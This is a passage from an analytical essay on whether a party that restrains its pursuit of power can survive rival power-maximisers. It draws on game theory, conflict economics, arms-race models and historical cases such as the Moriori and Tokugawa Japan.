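### The button game

Assuming a fixed total rules out mutual ruin, but real rivals can destroy what they are fighting over. Christiano describes a world in which 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. The small group may threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. The large group can hardly make the same threat, because it has nearly everything to lose. People who do not care whether the world survives can also use productive but dangerous methods that others avoid. Christiano thinks this second problem is minor, because causing extinction by accident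 is much harder than causing it on purpose.

Dai designed a game to show that the possibility of ruin can determine who wins a contest even when nobody is ruined. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. A values a victory for B at 2, because it thinks a world run by B would still be fairly good, while B values a victory for A at 0.

A moves first and has a button. If A presses it, A has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise both are ruined. A can also surrender, so that B wins, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

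The way to solve such a game is to start from the end. If B receives the button, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrender is worth nothing. B will therefore press. Knowing this, A can work out what each first move leads to:

| A's first move | What follows | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins 60% of the time, otherwise ruin | 1.8 | 0 |
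| Pass | B presses and wins 60% of the time, otherwise ruin | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 | 3 |

A surrenders the whole prize to B, its less moderate rival, even though A has the same button with the same odds and could press it first. It does so because it would rather see B win than run a 40% risk of ruin. If A valued B's victory as little as B values A's, it would press the button and B would get nothing.

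The result depends on p, the chance that pressing the button brings victory, which is the same for both players. B presses only if 3p is more than 1.5, so p must be above 50%. A prefers surrendering to pressing only if 3p is less than 2, so p must be below about 67%. A therefore surrenders only when p is between 50% and about 67%. If p is lower, both players pass and let the even contest decide, which A values at 2.5. If p is higher, A presses the button. Dai's game shows that caution can leave a player worse off in this way, but not how often real contests fall within that range.

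One reply is that real parties can negotiate, and few are likely to have values so extreme that they would refuse a reasonable deal. Dai answered that easy negotiation would not help A. In the game, nobody presses the button, and already no other result would be better for both players. A does badly because only B can credibly threaten to risk ruin.

Another reply is that people who care about the very long run mostly want resources, and the total stock is nearly fixed. Dai disputes this too, citing the possibility of war and a model in which two players burn their resources in a race for a new galaxy.

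### Whether the values survive the wait

A party may imitate its rival's strategy perfectly for centuries and then find that it no longer holds the values it had planned to act on. Some of this danger has a technical solution. Bostrom points out that error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfectly reliable, and that software minds could check each copy against the original before running it. A biological society with good enough genetic technology could screen its embryos for unwanted mutations.

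Minds that are copied exactly can still change afterwards. They learn, meet new ideas, and may gain abilities whose effects nobody can fully predict. Bostrom thinks a society could rule out every unwelcome change only by banning experiment and social reform, and he does not think such a static world is worth having. Such a society would also compete poorly, which would defeat the purpose of putting off acting on its values.

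He suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent, before changing itself, gives others it trusts the power to undo the change if they judge that the agent would not have approved of it beforehand. A software mind could appoint a copy of itself as the overseer. This seems promising for a single large alteration with a clear before and after. It offers less protection against slow drift over centuries, because overseers who change during that time may come to approve of the drift, and overseers who keep themselves unchanged may no longer be able to understand what they are judging.

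Small annual shifts in values add up. Suppose that each year the holders of 0.1% of the party wealth still controlled by people with the original values become power-maximisers, and none turn back. Even if everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, people with the original values will control about 61% of the party's wealth after 500 years and 37% after 1,000. Bostrom observes that a stable population needs at least as many converts in the other direction.

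Not every change of values is a loss. Christiano imagines a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future, who had no obvious way to fulfil them. A noble who expected later generations to be wiser, and wanted their values to prevail, only needed to wait and keep civilisation from doing anything rash. Christiano leans towards this second noble's attitude because his own values come from many generations that each gave way to the next. He is more wary of changes unlike any in the past, such as those that genetic engineering might bring. A party planning to wait should therefore decide in advance which changes in values it would accept, and by what process.

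Competition also tends to make people value growth for its own sake, as Carlsmith and Schmookler observed, and selection within the competing group strengthens this tendency. Members who spend early on things they value, such as festivals, end up poorer, while those who like the work grow richer and gain more influence. By the time the group plans to stop competing, the people in charge may be those who least want to stop. Some people give to charity while young because they similarly fear that they will no longer want to give once they are rich.

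A party could try to avoid picking up the habits of competition by having someone else compete for it. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to watch over their children. The parents' love for their children directs the guard's work. In the same way, AI systems might earn money and fight on people's behalf while the people lived as they pleased. This would protect people only if the AI systems stayed loyal. A rival that did not mind what its agents came to value would not need to spend resources on checking their loyalty.

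The competition may also have no clear end. As long as serious rivals remain, the party that stops first loses ground, so each generation has the same reason to put off stopping. A party that means to stop therefore needs a stopping condition it can recognise, such as secure borders and the end of growth.

Even then, the party may not act on its values. A million people may all hope that play and friendship will survive into the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference. So each spends on something else, and what they all hoped for disappears. Bostrom suggests that they would do better to pay into a common fund for preserving such ways of life. A party could start such a fund while it was still competing. Each payment would slow its growth a little, but the party could act on some of its values before the competition ended.

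## Judging whether rivals can take what the restrained party holds

To judge how much a rival could seize from a party that has fallen behind, economists who study conflict use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's spending on arms into its share of whatever they are fighting over. The most common version is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where x is what the restrained party spends, y is what its rival spends, and p is the party's share. The exponent m is decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in military effort turns into an advantage in what is won. Gordon Tullock used the formula in 1980 to study lobbying. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied the same approach to battles, lawsuits, strikes and quarrels between siblings.

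Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, and the restrained party spends 10 on arms while its rival spends 40. At m = 1 the party keeps 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. At m = 2 the rival's 4-to-1 advantage counts as 16 to 1, and the party keeps 6%. At m = 0.5 it counts as only 2 to 1, and the party keeps 33%.

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, relate a contest's decisiveness, m, to luck. When m is close to zero, the contest is a lottery in which the size of the armies hardly matters, but the bigger army almost always wins if m is very large.

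These percentages apply only to what the rival can reach. After paying for arms, the party has 90 units left and its rival has 60. If all 150 are at stake and m is 1, the party ends up with 30 and the rival with 120. But if each side can protect four-fifths of what it has left, the party ends up with 78 and the rival with 72. The party comes out ahead whenever less than a quarter of each side's remaining wealth is at stake, because it spent less on weapons.

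The formula can also give the chance of winning everything, and an all-or-nothing contest is much worse for a party that wants to last. A state with a 5% chance of being conquered in any decade has a 60% chance of surviving a century but only an 8% chance of surviving five centuries.

### Refuges and unarmed parties

Under Tullock's formula a party with no arms loses everything, however small the rival's army is. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, since even an unopposed conqueror has trouble finding and carrying off all the spoils. He proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two efforts:

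p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k sets how decisive a difference in spending is. With k = 0.04, a party that spends 10 against a rival's 40 keeps 23%, and one that spends nothing still keeps 17%. Hirshleifer expected Tullock's version to suit open battlefields where both sides are well informed and their weapons keep working, and his own to suit places with refuges, poor information and tired conquerors.

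His version allows for surrender and for peace. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other values it at 100. The first side spends about 66 on arms, and the second does best to spend nothing and keep the 7% that the victor fails to collect. If both value the prize at 100, neither gains by arming first. Under Tullock's formula, two unarmed neighbours can never stay unarmed, because either could take everything by hiring a single soldier.

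But growth can make refuges useless. If both economies and both sides' military spending grow tenfold, the party spends 100 against 400. It still gets 20% under Tullock's formula, but less than a thousandth of 1% under Hirshleifer's.

### When winning pays for the next war

A single contest understates the danger, because land and factories captured this year pay for next year's army. Suppose the two sides start with equal holdings and divide everything again each round by Tullock's formula. The restrained party always spends 10% of its holdings on arms and its rival 40%. The party's share then develops as follows:

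| Decisiveness (m) | After one round | After three rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | almost 0% | 0% |

When decisiveness (m) is below 1, the restrained party's share settles at a positive level, because each extra unit of arms brings the rival less than the one before. When m is 1 or above, the restrained party's share falls towards zero. High decisiveness can also destroy a party that spends the same fraction on arms as its rival. If one side starts with 60 units and the other with 40, the larger side has over 99.8% of the total after four rounds at m = 2, while at m = 0.5 the gap closes.

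Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, argues that rivals with no ruler above them can keep coexisting only if decisiveness is low enough and every party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy gives way to a hierarchy or to a formless state he calls "amorphy". In *The macrotechnology of conflict* (2000), he adds that each success makes further success easier, so one party will probably dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low.

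The weakest premise of Schmookler's parable is that a society with more power can displace or remake one with less. Hirshleifer's conditions show when that is likely to be true. At m = 0.5, the restrained party in the table keeps a fifth of everything indefinitely, if a fifth is enough to live on.

Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor, but armies are made up of people who would each prefer that others do the fighting. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, added this problem to the model and found that rivals could coexist even with m above 1, although high decisiveness made the balance easier to upset. A rival whose soldiers shirk is less dangerous than one would expect from its wealth. The same problem can also weaken the restrained party, and a power-maximiser may be more willing to force its people to fight.

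### How a poorer side can hold its own

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) observes that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones. A poorer side has more to gain by taking some of its neighbour's output than by adding to its own, so it puts a larger fraction of its resources into fighting than the richer side does.

For example, suppose a rich side has 120 units of resources and a poor side has 80. Each splits them between arms and production, and they then divide their total output by Tullock's formula with m = 1. If one side spends 50 on arms, the other does best by also spending 50. Together they produce 100 and each gets 50, so the poor side has completely closed the gap.

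Higher decisiveness makes each side want to spend more. At m = 2 both spend about 67, and at m = 4 both spend 80, which is all the poor side has. When m is above 4, the rich side outspends the poor side and gets the larger share. Hirshleifer likewise finds that the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when decisiveness is high enough.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the idea in a laboratory with 279 participants and found support for it. They mention Vietnam as a case in which a small nation defeated a larger one.

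The paradox gives little protection to a party whose values limit how hard it will fight. Suppose the side with 80 units refuses to spend more than a tenth of them on arms. With m = 1, its rival's best reply to those 8 units is to spend 32. Because the two sides spend much less on arms, they produce 160 units between them instead of 100. But the restrained party gets only 32 of these, 18 fewer than it would without the limit, while its rival gets 128, which is 78 more. A party that restrains itself in other ways, such as by taking long holidays or trading honestly, can still fight as hard as the paradox requires.

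### Offence and defence

So far a unit of arms has counted equally on both sides. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, include a term for the defender's advantage:

p = φx^m / (φx^m + (1 − φ)y^m)

When the armies are equal, the party keeps a share φ, so it has the advantage if φ is above one half. With m = 1 and φ = 0.8, a party that spends 10 against a rival's 40 keeps half, instead of the fifth it would keep without the advantage. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, attribute such an advantage to better weapons or favourable geography.

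The offence–defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the idea central to the study of war in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. He also asks whether a state does better to strike first or to wait, given the forces it already has.

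Jervis considers both the balance between attack and defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The security dilemma in his title is that a state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe, and they may arm in reply. Neighbours fear fortresses less than tanks because a fortress cannot cross a border. A restrained party is therefore best placed when defence is easier than attack and other states can see that its weapons are defensive. When attack is easier and every weapon could serve either purpose, even a state that wants only to be left alone may feel it has to strike first.

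The balance also determines how long a party can grow more slowly than its rival and still defend itself. Suppose a dollar of defence offsets four dollars of attack, and the two sides start equally rich and spend the same fraction of their wealth on arms. If the party grows one percentage point a year more slowly, its rival will be four times as rich after about 139 years, and the defensive advantage will be used up. Each doubling of the advantage adds about 70 years. A party that spent only a quarter as much as its rival from the start would have no margin.

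Nobody has found a reliable way to measure the balance between attack and defence. Most weapons help both sides, since a tank can lead an invasion or counter-attack against one. In 1914 the general staffs of Europe expected quick offensives to succeed, but the Western Front hardly moved for more than three years. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, although the Allies had comparable numbers of tanks. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed in 1998 to compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs with the cost of the defender's forces, assuming that both sides use them well. But estimating what an attacker needs requires predicting how the war would go.

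The balance may also change with the amount each side spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, increased investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, invaders can slip through gaps in a frontier until the defending army is large enough to guard all of it. If this is right, a lightly armed party can become less safe when both sides spend a little more.

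Battle records give only rough evidence on decisiveness. Jia and Skaperdas note that few researchers have tried to estimate these functions from real fighting. Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt came close in *On the Production of Victory* (2002), which covers battles from 1600 to 1973. Jia and Skaperdas report that, in this study, raising the attacker's advantage in numbers by one step, say from 2:1 to 3:1, improved its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. Tullock's formula gives a gain of about that size at m = 0.5, but also at about m = 4, where attackers with twice the numbers nearly always win.

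Better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by 45 percentage points and better morale by 27, while technology had no clear effect. But the historians who scored leadership and morale knew who had won, and may have given the winners higher scores because of it. Most of the armies also faced opponents with broadly similar weapons, so the finding about technology is weak evidence about wars where one side has guns and the other has spears.

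Dan Reiter and Allan Stam used the same collection of battles to compare political systems. They found that the armies of democracies showed more initiative and better leadership, which would offset some of the power that democracies give up by restraining their rulers. But democracy accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in either quality. Results in battle may also differ from the result of the war, since a country can lose many battles and keep its territory, or lose everything in one.

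### Farmers and foragers

The spread of farming is the oldest test of Schmookler's claim. People in the Near East began to farm around 9500 BC, and farming reached Britain around 4000 BC, crossing Europe at an average of roughly a kilometre a year. Assadi sees this as a case where competition between communities changed the world without anyone choosing the result.

Archaeologists long disagreed about whether farmers replaced foragers or foragers learned to farm. Ancient DNA shows that both happened. Most early European farmers descended largely from people in what is now Turkey, and in Britain the newcomers replaced nearly all of the earlier population. But in central Turkey itself and in parts of the Baltic, local foragers seem to have taken up farming or herding with little immigration at first. The replacement of foragers corresponds to displacement in Schmookler's parable, and their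 adoption of farming or herding corresponds to imitation.

The evidence that farmers won by fighting is weaker. A mass grave at Talheim in Germany, from about 5000 BC, holds 34 people, but they were farmers and their killers apparently used farmers' tools. Farmers may have prevailed mostly by having more children and clearing more land. Near Hagen, also in Germany, people who lived by fishing and foraging buried their dead in the same cave as farmers for about 2,000 years after farming arrived. Schmookler's theory allows for the replacement of foragers to take this long.

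Farming is a better test of selection than of restraint, because the archaeological record rarely shows why a given group of foragers didn't farm. Some may have valued their way of life too much to give it up, but others had no seed or lived on land where crops grew badly.

### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of mainland New Zealand, are a much clearer case of restraint. Their Polynesian ancestors settled there around 1500. According to Moriori tradition, a chief named Nunuku-whenua ended early feuds by forbidding killing. Men could still settle a quarrel with wooden staffs, but they had to stop at first blood.

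In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived with guns on a European ship. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, held a council. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders argued that Nunuku's law was a sacred obligation that they could not drop when it became inconvenient. The Moriori chose to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left.

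Schmookler's theory fits these events closely. The invaders had left their home in Taranaki under pressure from neighbours with muskets, so conquest in one place pushed armed people into another. Schmookler also argues that conquerors are most likely to wipe out a people when the difference in power is large and they value the land more than its inhabitants' labour. When two societies are at a similar level, a conqueror can collect the taxes and leave village life much as it was.

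It is less certain that the law itself caused the defeat. The Moriori outnumbered the newcomers by nearly two to one, and a surprise attack in the first days might have succeeded. But the newcomers had guns and experience of war, and the Moriori had neither. Sealers and whalers had also brought diseases to the islands since 1791. Nunuku's law had probably saved many lives over several centuries when no rival was near enough to exploit it.

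The Moriori survived the conquest, though they lost their independence and most of their people. Colonial writers spread the false story that they were a separate race whom the Māori had driven from the mainland, and many New Zealanders came to believe that they had died out. Their descendants still live on the islands and elsewhere in New Zealand and still honour their central value, Nunuku's law. In 2021 they obtained a settlement from the government that included land and money.

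### The Andamanese

The Andaman Islands in the Bay of Bengal show how much a people's survival depends on whether an outsider wants what it has. Britain founded a permanent penal colony there in 1858. The Great Andamanese, who lived nearest to it, then probably numbered several thousand. Some fought the settlers with bows and lost, but diseases such as measles caused most of the deaths. Census officials counted 625 Great Andamanese in 1901 and 19 in 1961.

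The Sentinelese, who live on a small island west of South Andaman with no good harbour, have kept their independence. They shoot at people who land, and killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. Estimates of their number run from a few dozen to a few hundred. They could not stop an army, and the contest success function would give them almost no chance of winning. But India would gain little from taking the island, and its government forbids anyone to approach.

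No evidence suggests that the Sentinelese gave up power out of principle, so they are not a case of restraint in the strict sense. Their survival shows that a very weak society can last beside a very strong one when conquest is not worth the trouble and the strong society has scruples. The Sentinelese control neither condition, and their bows would not protect them if someone found a valuable mineral on their island or a government with other values came to power in Delhi.

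### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Japan the best-known example of a society that turned away from a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought firearms in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in very large numbers. After taking control in 1603, the Tokugawa shoguns required gunmakers to be licensed and limited production. According to Perrin, the samurai preferred the sword for reasons of honour and taste, and Japan went without serious gun warfare for more than two centuries.

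Historians of Japan have objected to much of this. The shoguns and regional lords kept their guns, and villagers owned many more for hunting and scaring animals away from crops. Demand for new weapons fell mainly because the wars had stopped. The controls also helped the shoguns, who had already won, by keeping guns away from possible rebels. A policy that protects the ruler's power at home is not restraint, although it may weaken the country abroad.

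Whatever the motive, Japan fell behind European military technology but kept its independence for about 250 years. The sea protected it, and no foreign power seriously tried to conquer it. That protection failed in 1853, when four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay. Japan had to sign unequal treaties, but it did not become a colony. A new government took over in 1868, copied Western armies and industry, and defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

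Japan could catch up because it had a large population, skilled craftsmen, an effective administration and time. About fifteen years passed between Perry's arrival and the fall of the shogunate, whereas the Moriori had only a few days to respond. A party that plans to arm only when danger comes needs to know how much warning it will get. It may also find, as Japan did, that it ends up copying much more than its rivals' weapons. Japan's new government abolished the samurai as a class within a decade, and by 1910 it had annexed Korea.

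### Counting societies and states

Testing a theory takes more cases than illustrating it does. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2022) studied why societies grew larger and more complex over the past 10,000 years, using Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists record the features of past societies century by century. They tested 17 possible causes, including warfare, farming, religion and the provision of public goods, in more than 100,000 combinations. They looked for causes that predicted a society's later complexity after accounting for its earlier complexity and the influence of its neighbours.

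The best model combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. This supports Schmookler's claim that military competition shaped the societies that exist today. It gives less support to his bleaker conclusion, because a large and complex society may be kinder to its members than a small one. The study measured weapons more directly than fighting, and did not record whether any society had refused a weapon on principle.

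New weapons could have spread by conquest or by imitation. *War or peace?*, a theoretical study of people who learn from repeated encounters, finds that in some versions of its model a small percentage of aggressive individuals gradually leads everyone else to copy them. Other starting conditions lead to lasting peace.

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that 66 of the roughly 200 states that had existed since 1816 lost control of their foreign policy to another state, 50 of them through violence. The states in greatest danger were buffers, which lie between two rivals. Each rival may prefer to leave the buffer alone but fears that the other will take it first, so a restrained buffer state can lose its independence without provoking anyone.

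Conquest has very rarely ended a state since 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam after winning the war in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Fazal attributes the rarity of conquest to a norm against it that the United States promoted and enforced. Nuclear weapons and the growth of trade may also have helped, but the effects of the three are hard to separate because they arrived at about the same time. Dan Altman showed in 2020 that attempts to seize pieces of territory have continued. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a far larger attack on a neighbour's independence.

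Conquests can also reverse. In 1984, Schmookler named Lithuania and Tibet as weak societies that powerful neighbours had absorbed. Tibet is still under Chinese rule, but Lithuania declared its independence in 1990 and the Soviet Union collapsed the following year. Whether Lithuania supports or undermines his theory therefore depends on when the outcome is judged.

The choice of cases can distort all such evidence. Suppose that 100 societies practised some form of restraint and rivals conquered ten of them. If historians know about nine of those ten, because conquerors write reports, but about only nine of the 90 that nobody attacked, half of the known cases will have ended in conquest, although the true rate is one in ten. Historians can also undercount conquests, because invaders may have wiped out some peoples before anyone wrote about them.

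Examples of survival have a similar problem. Costa Rica has lasted well since abolishing its army in 1948, but a defence treaty and American power discourage invasion in its region. Fazal reduces the bias by starting from a list of states and then checking what happened to each, but her list omits most of the small and stateless societies that European empires took over in the nineteenth century, including the Moriori and the Great Andamanese.

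## Choosing how to answer a rival's arms build-up

When a neighbour starts buying weapons, a restrained party has to guess why. A frightened neighbour may stop if the party holds back, but one bent on conquest will carry on and find the party weaker. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who drove ambulances in the First World War, put both motives into a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

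dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the restrained party's stock of arms, y is its rival's, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which the two stocks grow. For the restrained party, k is how strongly it reacts to its rival's weapons, a is how much the cost of its own weapons slows its build-up, and g is a grievance or ambition that would make it arm even if its rival were unarmed. For the rival, l, b and h have the same meanings.

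The race comes to rest where both speeds are zero:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

In a Richardson model of an arms race, the two sides' arms stocks settle at stable levels only if ab, the product of their restraint coefficients, is greater than kl, the product of their fear coefficients. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret this as a requirement that the two sides' economic self-restraint outweigh their mutual fear. If kl is larger, each round of purchases provokes a bigger one and both stocks grow without limit.

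Suppose a = b = 1, k = l = 0.8 and g = h = 1. Both sides settle at 5. If the party stops reacting, so that k = 0, it settles at 1 and its rival at 1.8, because most of the rival's weapons were a response to the party's own. If instead ambition alone drives the rival, with l = 0 and h = 4, the rival settles at 4 whatever the party does.

| | Party reacts (k = 0.8) | Party stops reacting (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|
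| **Fearful rival** | Party 5, rival 5 | Party 1, rival 1.8 |
| **Ambitious rival** | Party 4.2, rival 4 | Party 1, rival 4 |

A party that stops reacting saves money, and under Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 1, it would still win 36% of whatever is at stake against the fearful rival and 20% against the ambitious one. If each side has 20 units of resources, the party does better by not reacting as long as the share of each side's remaining wealth at stake is below 70% against the fearful rival, or about 25% against the ambitious one.

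One side can also stop a runaway arms race without the other's help. If k and l are both 1.2, then kl is 1.44 and the race never settles. If the party stops reacting, kl falls to zero, and the party settles at 1 and its rival at 2.2. Lowering k to 0.5 is also enough to stop the race, though the two sides then settle at higher levels, 3.75 and 5.5.

Slow reactions can destabilise an arms race that would otherwise settle. Intelligence reports, parliamentary debates and factory building all take time, and Faria and Martynyuk calculate how long the delay can be before the race becomes unstable when both sides act on old figures. In the first example the limit is 0.87, where one unit of time is how long a stock of arms takes to shrink to 37% of its size without new purchases. With a longer delay, the two sides overshoot and correct in ever wider swings. If the party stops reacting, the limit rises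 to 1.57.

However, the party cannot see l and h. The fearful rival in the example holds 5 units and the ambitious one 4, so counting weapons will not reveal which kind of rival the party faces. The party would have to change its own stock and see how the rival responded. Researchers have found only weak evidence of such reactions in the records of past rivalries.

### How a little fear can arm everyone

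Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, but thinking may not help much. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) imagine two governments deciding simultaneously whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government loses d if only the other has the weapon and gains µ if only it does. Building reduces a government's payoff by c, which reflects the expense, moral qualms and political trouble involved. Each government knows its own c but not the other's.

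A government whose cost lies between µ and d wants to build only if it thinks the other probably will. Two such governments could both hold back if they knew each other's costs. But a government whose cost is below µ builds regardless of what the other does, and can be called a committed aggressor.

Suppose d is 10, µ is 0.4 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, so that 5% of governments are committed aggressors. A government that sees a 5% risk of facing one will build if its own cost is below 0.88. That is true of 11% of governments, so the risk of facing a rival that builds is 11%, and at that risk 18% will build. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and then 100%. Every government builds, although 95% would have preferred that none did.

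Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever F(c)d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the fraction of governments whose cost is c or less. In the example, it happens for any µ above zero. The chain breaks if few governments are nearly as aggressive as the committed ones. If the other 95% all had costs above 1, none of them would build at a 5% risk, and the risk would stay at 5%.

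The chain also requires each side to be uncertain about the other. If the rival knew that the restrained party's cost was above 0.88, there would be an outcome in which the party and every kind of rival except the committed 5% held back. A party with a well-known record of scruples can therefore calm a frightened rival, but a committed aggressor can infer from the same record that it may arm without facing a response.

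Talk can sometimes have the same effect. This is surprising because every government wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, and so has a reason to sound friendly. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both make friendly statements, while those in between, whose costs of arming are a little higher than the aggressors', make tough ones.

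If both governments talk tough, both then hold back from arming, because each has revealed that it is not a committed aggressor. They also hold back if both talk softly, unless one is lying. If one talks tough and the other talks softly, both arm. The in-between governments accept more arms races in return for knowing what the other side will do. They also leave the friendly group, and without them in it, fear no longer spreads from the aggressors to everyone else.

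Talk works well only if aggressors are rare. If µ in the example falls to 0.01, only one government in 800 is a committed aggressor. Every government still arms without talk, but with it both sides hold back about 85% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk achieves nothing, because each government gains by arming whatever its rival does.

Britain's dealings with Germany show what can go wrong. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" in which both countries would stop building battleships for a year, but Germany refused and the race went on. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's. Baliga and Sjöström count Hitler as an insincere dove, someone who signed agreements while his forces were still weak but did not mean to keep them.

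### Matching, holding back and small first steps

A party that matches its rival weapon for weapon preserves the balance and gives an aggressor no advantage to exploit, but this policy is expensive against a fearful rival. If k rises from 0.8 to 1 in Richardson's example, the two sides settle at 10 and 9 instead of 5 and 5, and if l also rises to 1, they never settle. Unconditional restraint leads to far fewer weapons when the rival is afraid, but leaves the party exposed when the rival is ambitious. A party that does not know which kind of rival it faces needs a way to find out without risking its survival.

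In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed "an arms race in reverse", in which one side makes a series of small concessions and invites the other to respond. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces his rules. The side making concessions should take bigger risks only as the other reciprocates. Its steps should be hard to predict and vary in kind and place, covering trade or science as well as weapons. It must be sincere, announce each step publicly in advance, and continue for a considerable time even if the other side doesn't respond. The policy is therefore unconditional for a while, but that side risks only what it can bear to lose.

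President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev halted production of strategic bombers five days later, and within ten days of the speech negotiators had agreed on an emergency communications link. By autumn the exchange had stalled. The Soviet Union had begun to offer its own initiatives, and the United States had to answer them or lose the goodwill it had gained. West Germany also objected, and an American election was approaching.

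The episode supports Osgood less than it appears to. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of Osgood's plan at the time and that Kennedy had nothing in mind beyond the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had also brought the two countries close to nuclear war eight months earlier, which gave both a strong reason to respond.

Mikhail Gorbachev was less successful in 1985. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August and kept to the moratorium for about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) give several reasons for the American refusal to stop testing. Ronald Reagan believed that the Soviet Union had finished its current round of tests and so gave up little by stopping, while the United States was in the middle of renewing its arsenal. Officials remembered that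 Khrushchev had started a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly abandoned it three years later. Gorbachev had also announced his plan on television the day after writing to Reagan, which made it look like propaganda. Osgood had wanted public announcements, but Bidgood and Revill advise governments to tell the other side privately first.

An aggressor might also take a step that carries little risk, so such a step does little to reassure a rival. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that restraint can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a later version of the model in which two states meet twice, first over something small and then over something important. If both hold back in the second meeting, a trustworthy state gets 2 and a hostile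 one gets 1. A state that presses on while the other holds back gets 1 if it is trustworthy and 2 if it is hostile. Either kind gets −1 if it holds back alone, and 0 if both press on.

Let t be the chance that the other side is trustworthy, and let the payoffs in the first meeting be α times those in the second. A hostile state that holds back in the first meeting gives up α, whatever the other side does. In return, it can exploit a trustworthy state in the second meeting, which is worth 2t on average. It will not pretend to be trustworthy if α is greater than 2t.

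A trustworthy state that holds back first gains α if the other side is trustworthy, which has probability t, and loses α if it is hostile. If t is below one half, the state loses α(1 − 2t) on average by holding back, but gains 2t on average from cooperation in the second meeting. It will therefore hold back first if α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

When the level of trust, t, is one third, a first step separates trustworthy from untrustworthy parties if it is between 0.67 and 2 times as important as the second meeting. When t is one tenth, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd is right that a suitable first step exists at any level of trust above zero, but a party can easily miss it when trust is low.

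Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money. As the theory predicts, trustworthy pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were medium. When the first-round stakes were a fifth as large as the second-round stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so such moves revealed little. When the first-round stakes were twice as large, trustworthy players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but few players risked cooperating. With t at one third, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at medium stakes. Governments have far more information than these players, but they also have more to lose.

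### What conditional restraint needs

Kydd's trustworthy state holds back to build trust, but will arm if the other side betrays it. This is a form of conditional restraint, which means holding back only as long as the rival does, or only towards those who do. The simplest rule is tit-for-tat, in which a player holds back at the first meeting and afterwards copies the other's last move.

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each meeting there is a chance w that they will meet again. Two players who always hold back each earn 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which equals 3/(1 − w). A rival that always presses on against tit-for-tat earns 5 once and 1 at every later meeting, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). This is less than 3/(1 − w) if w is above one half.

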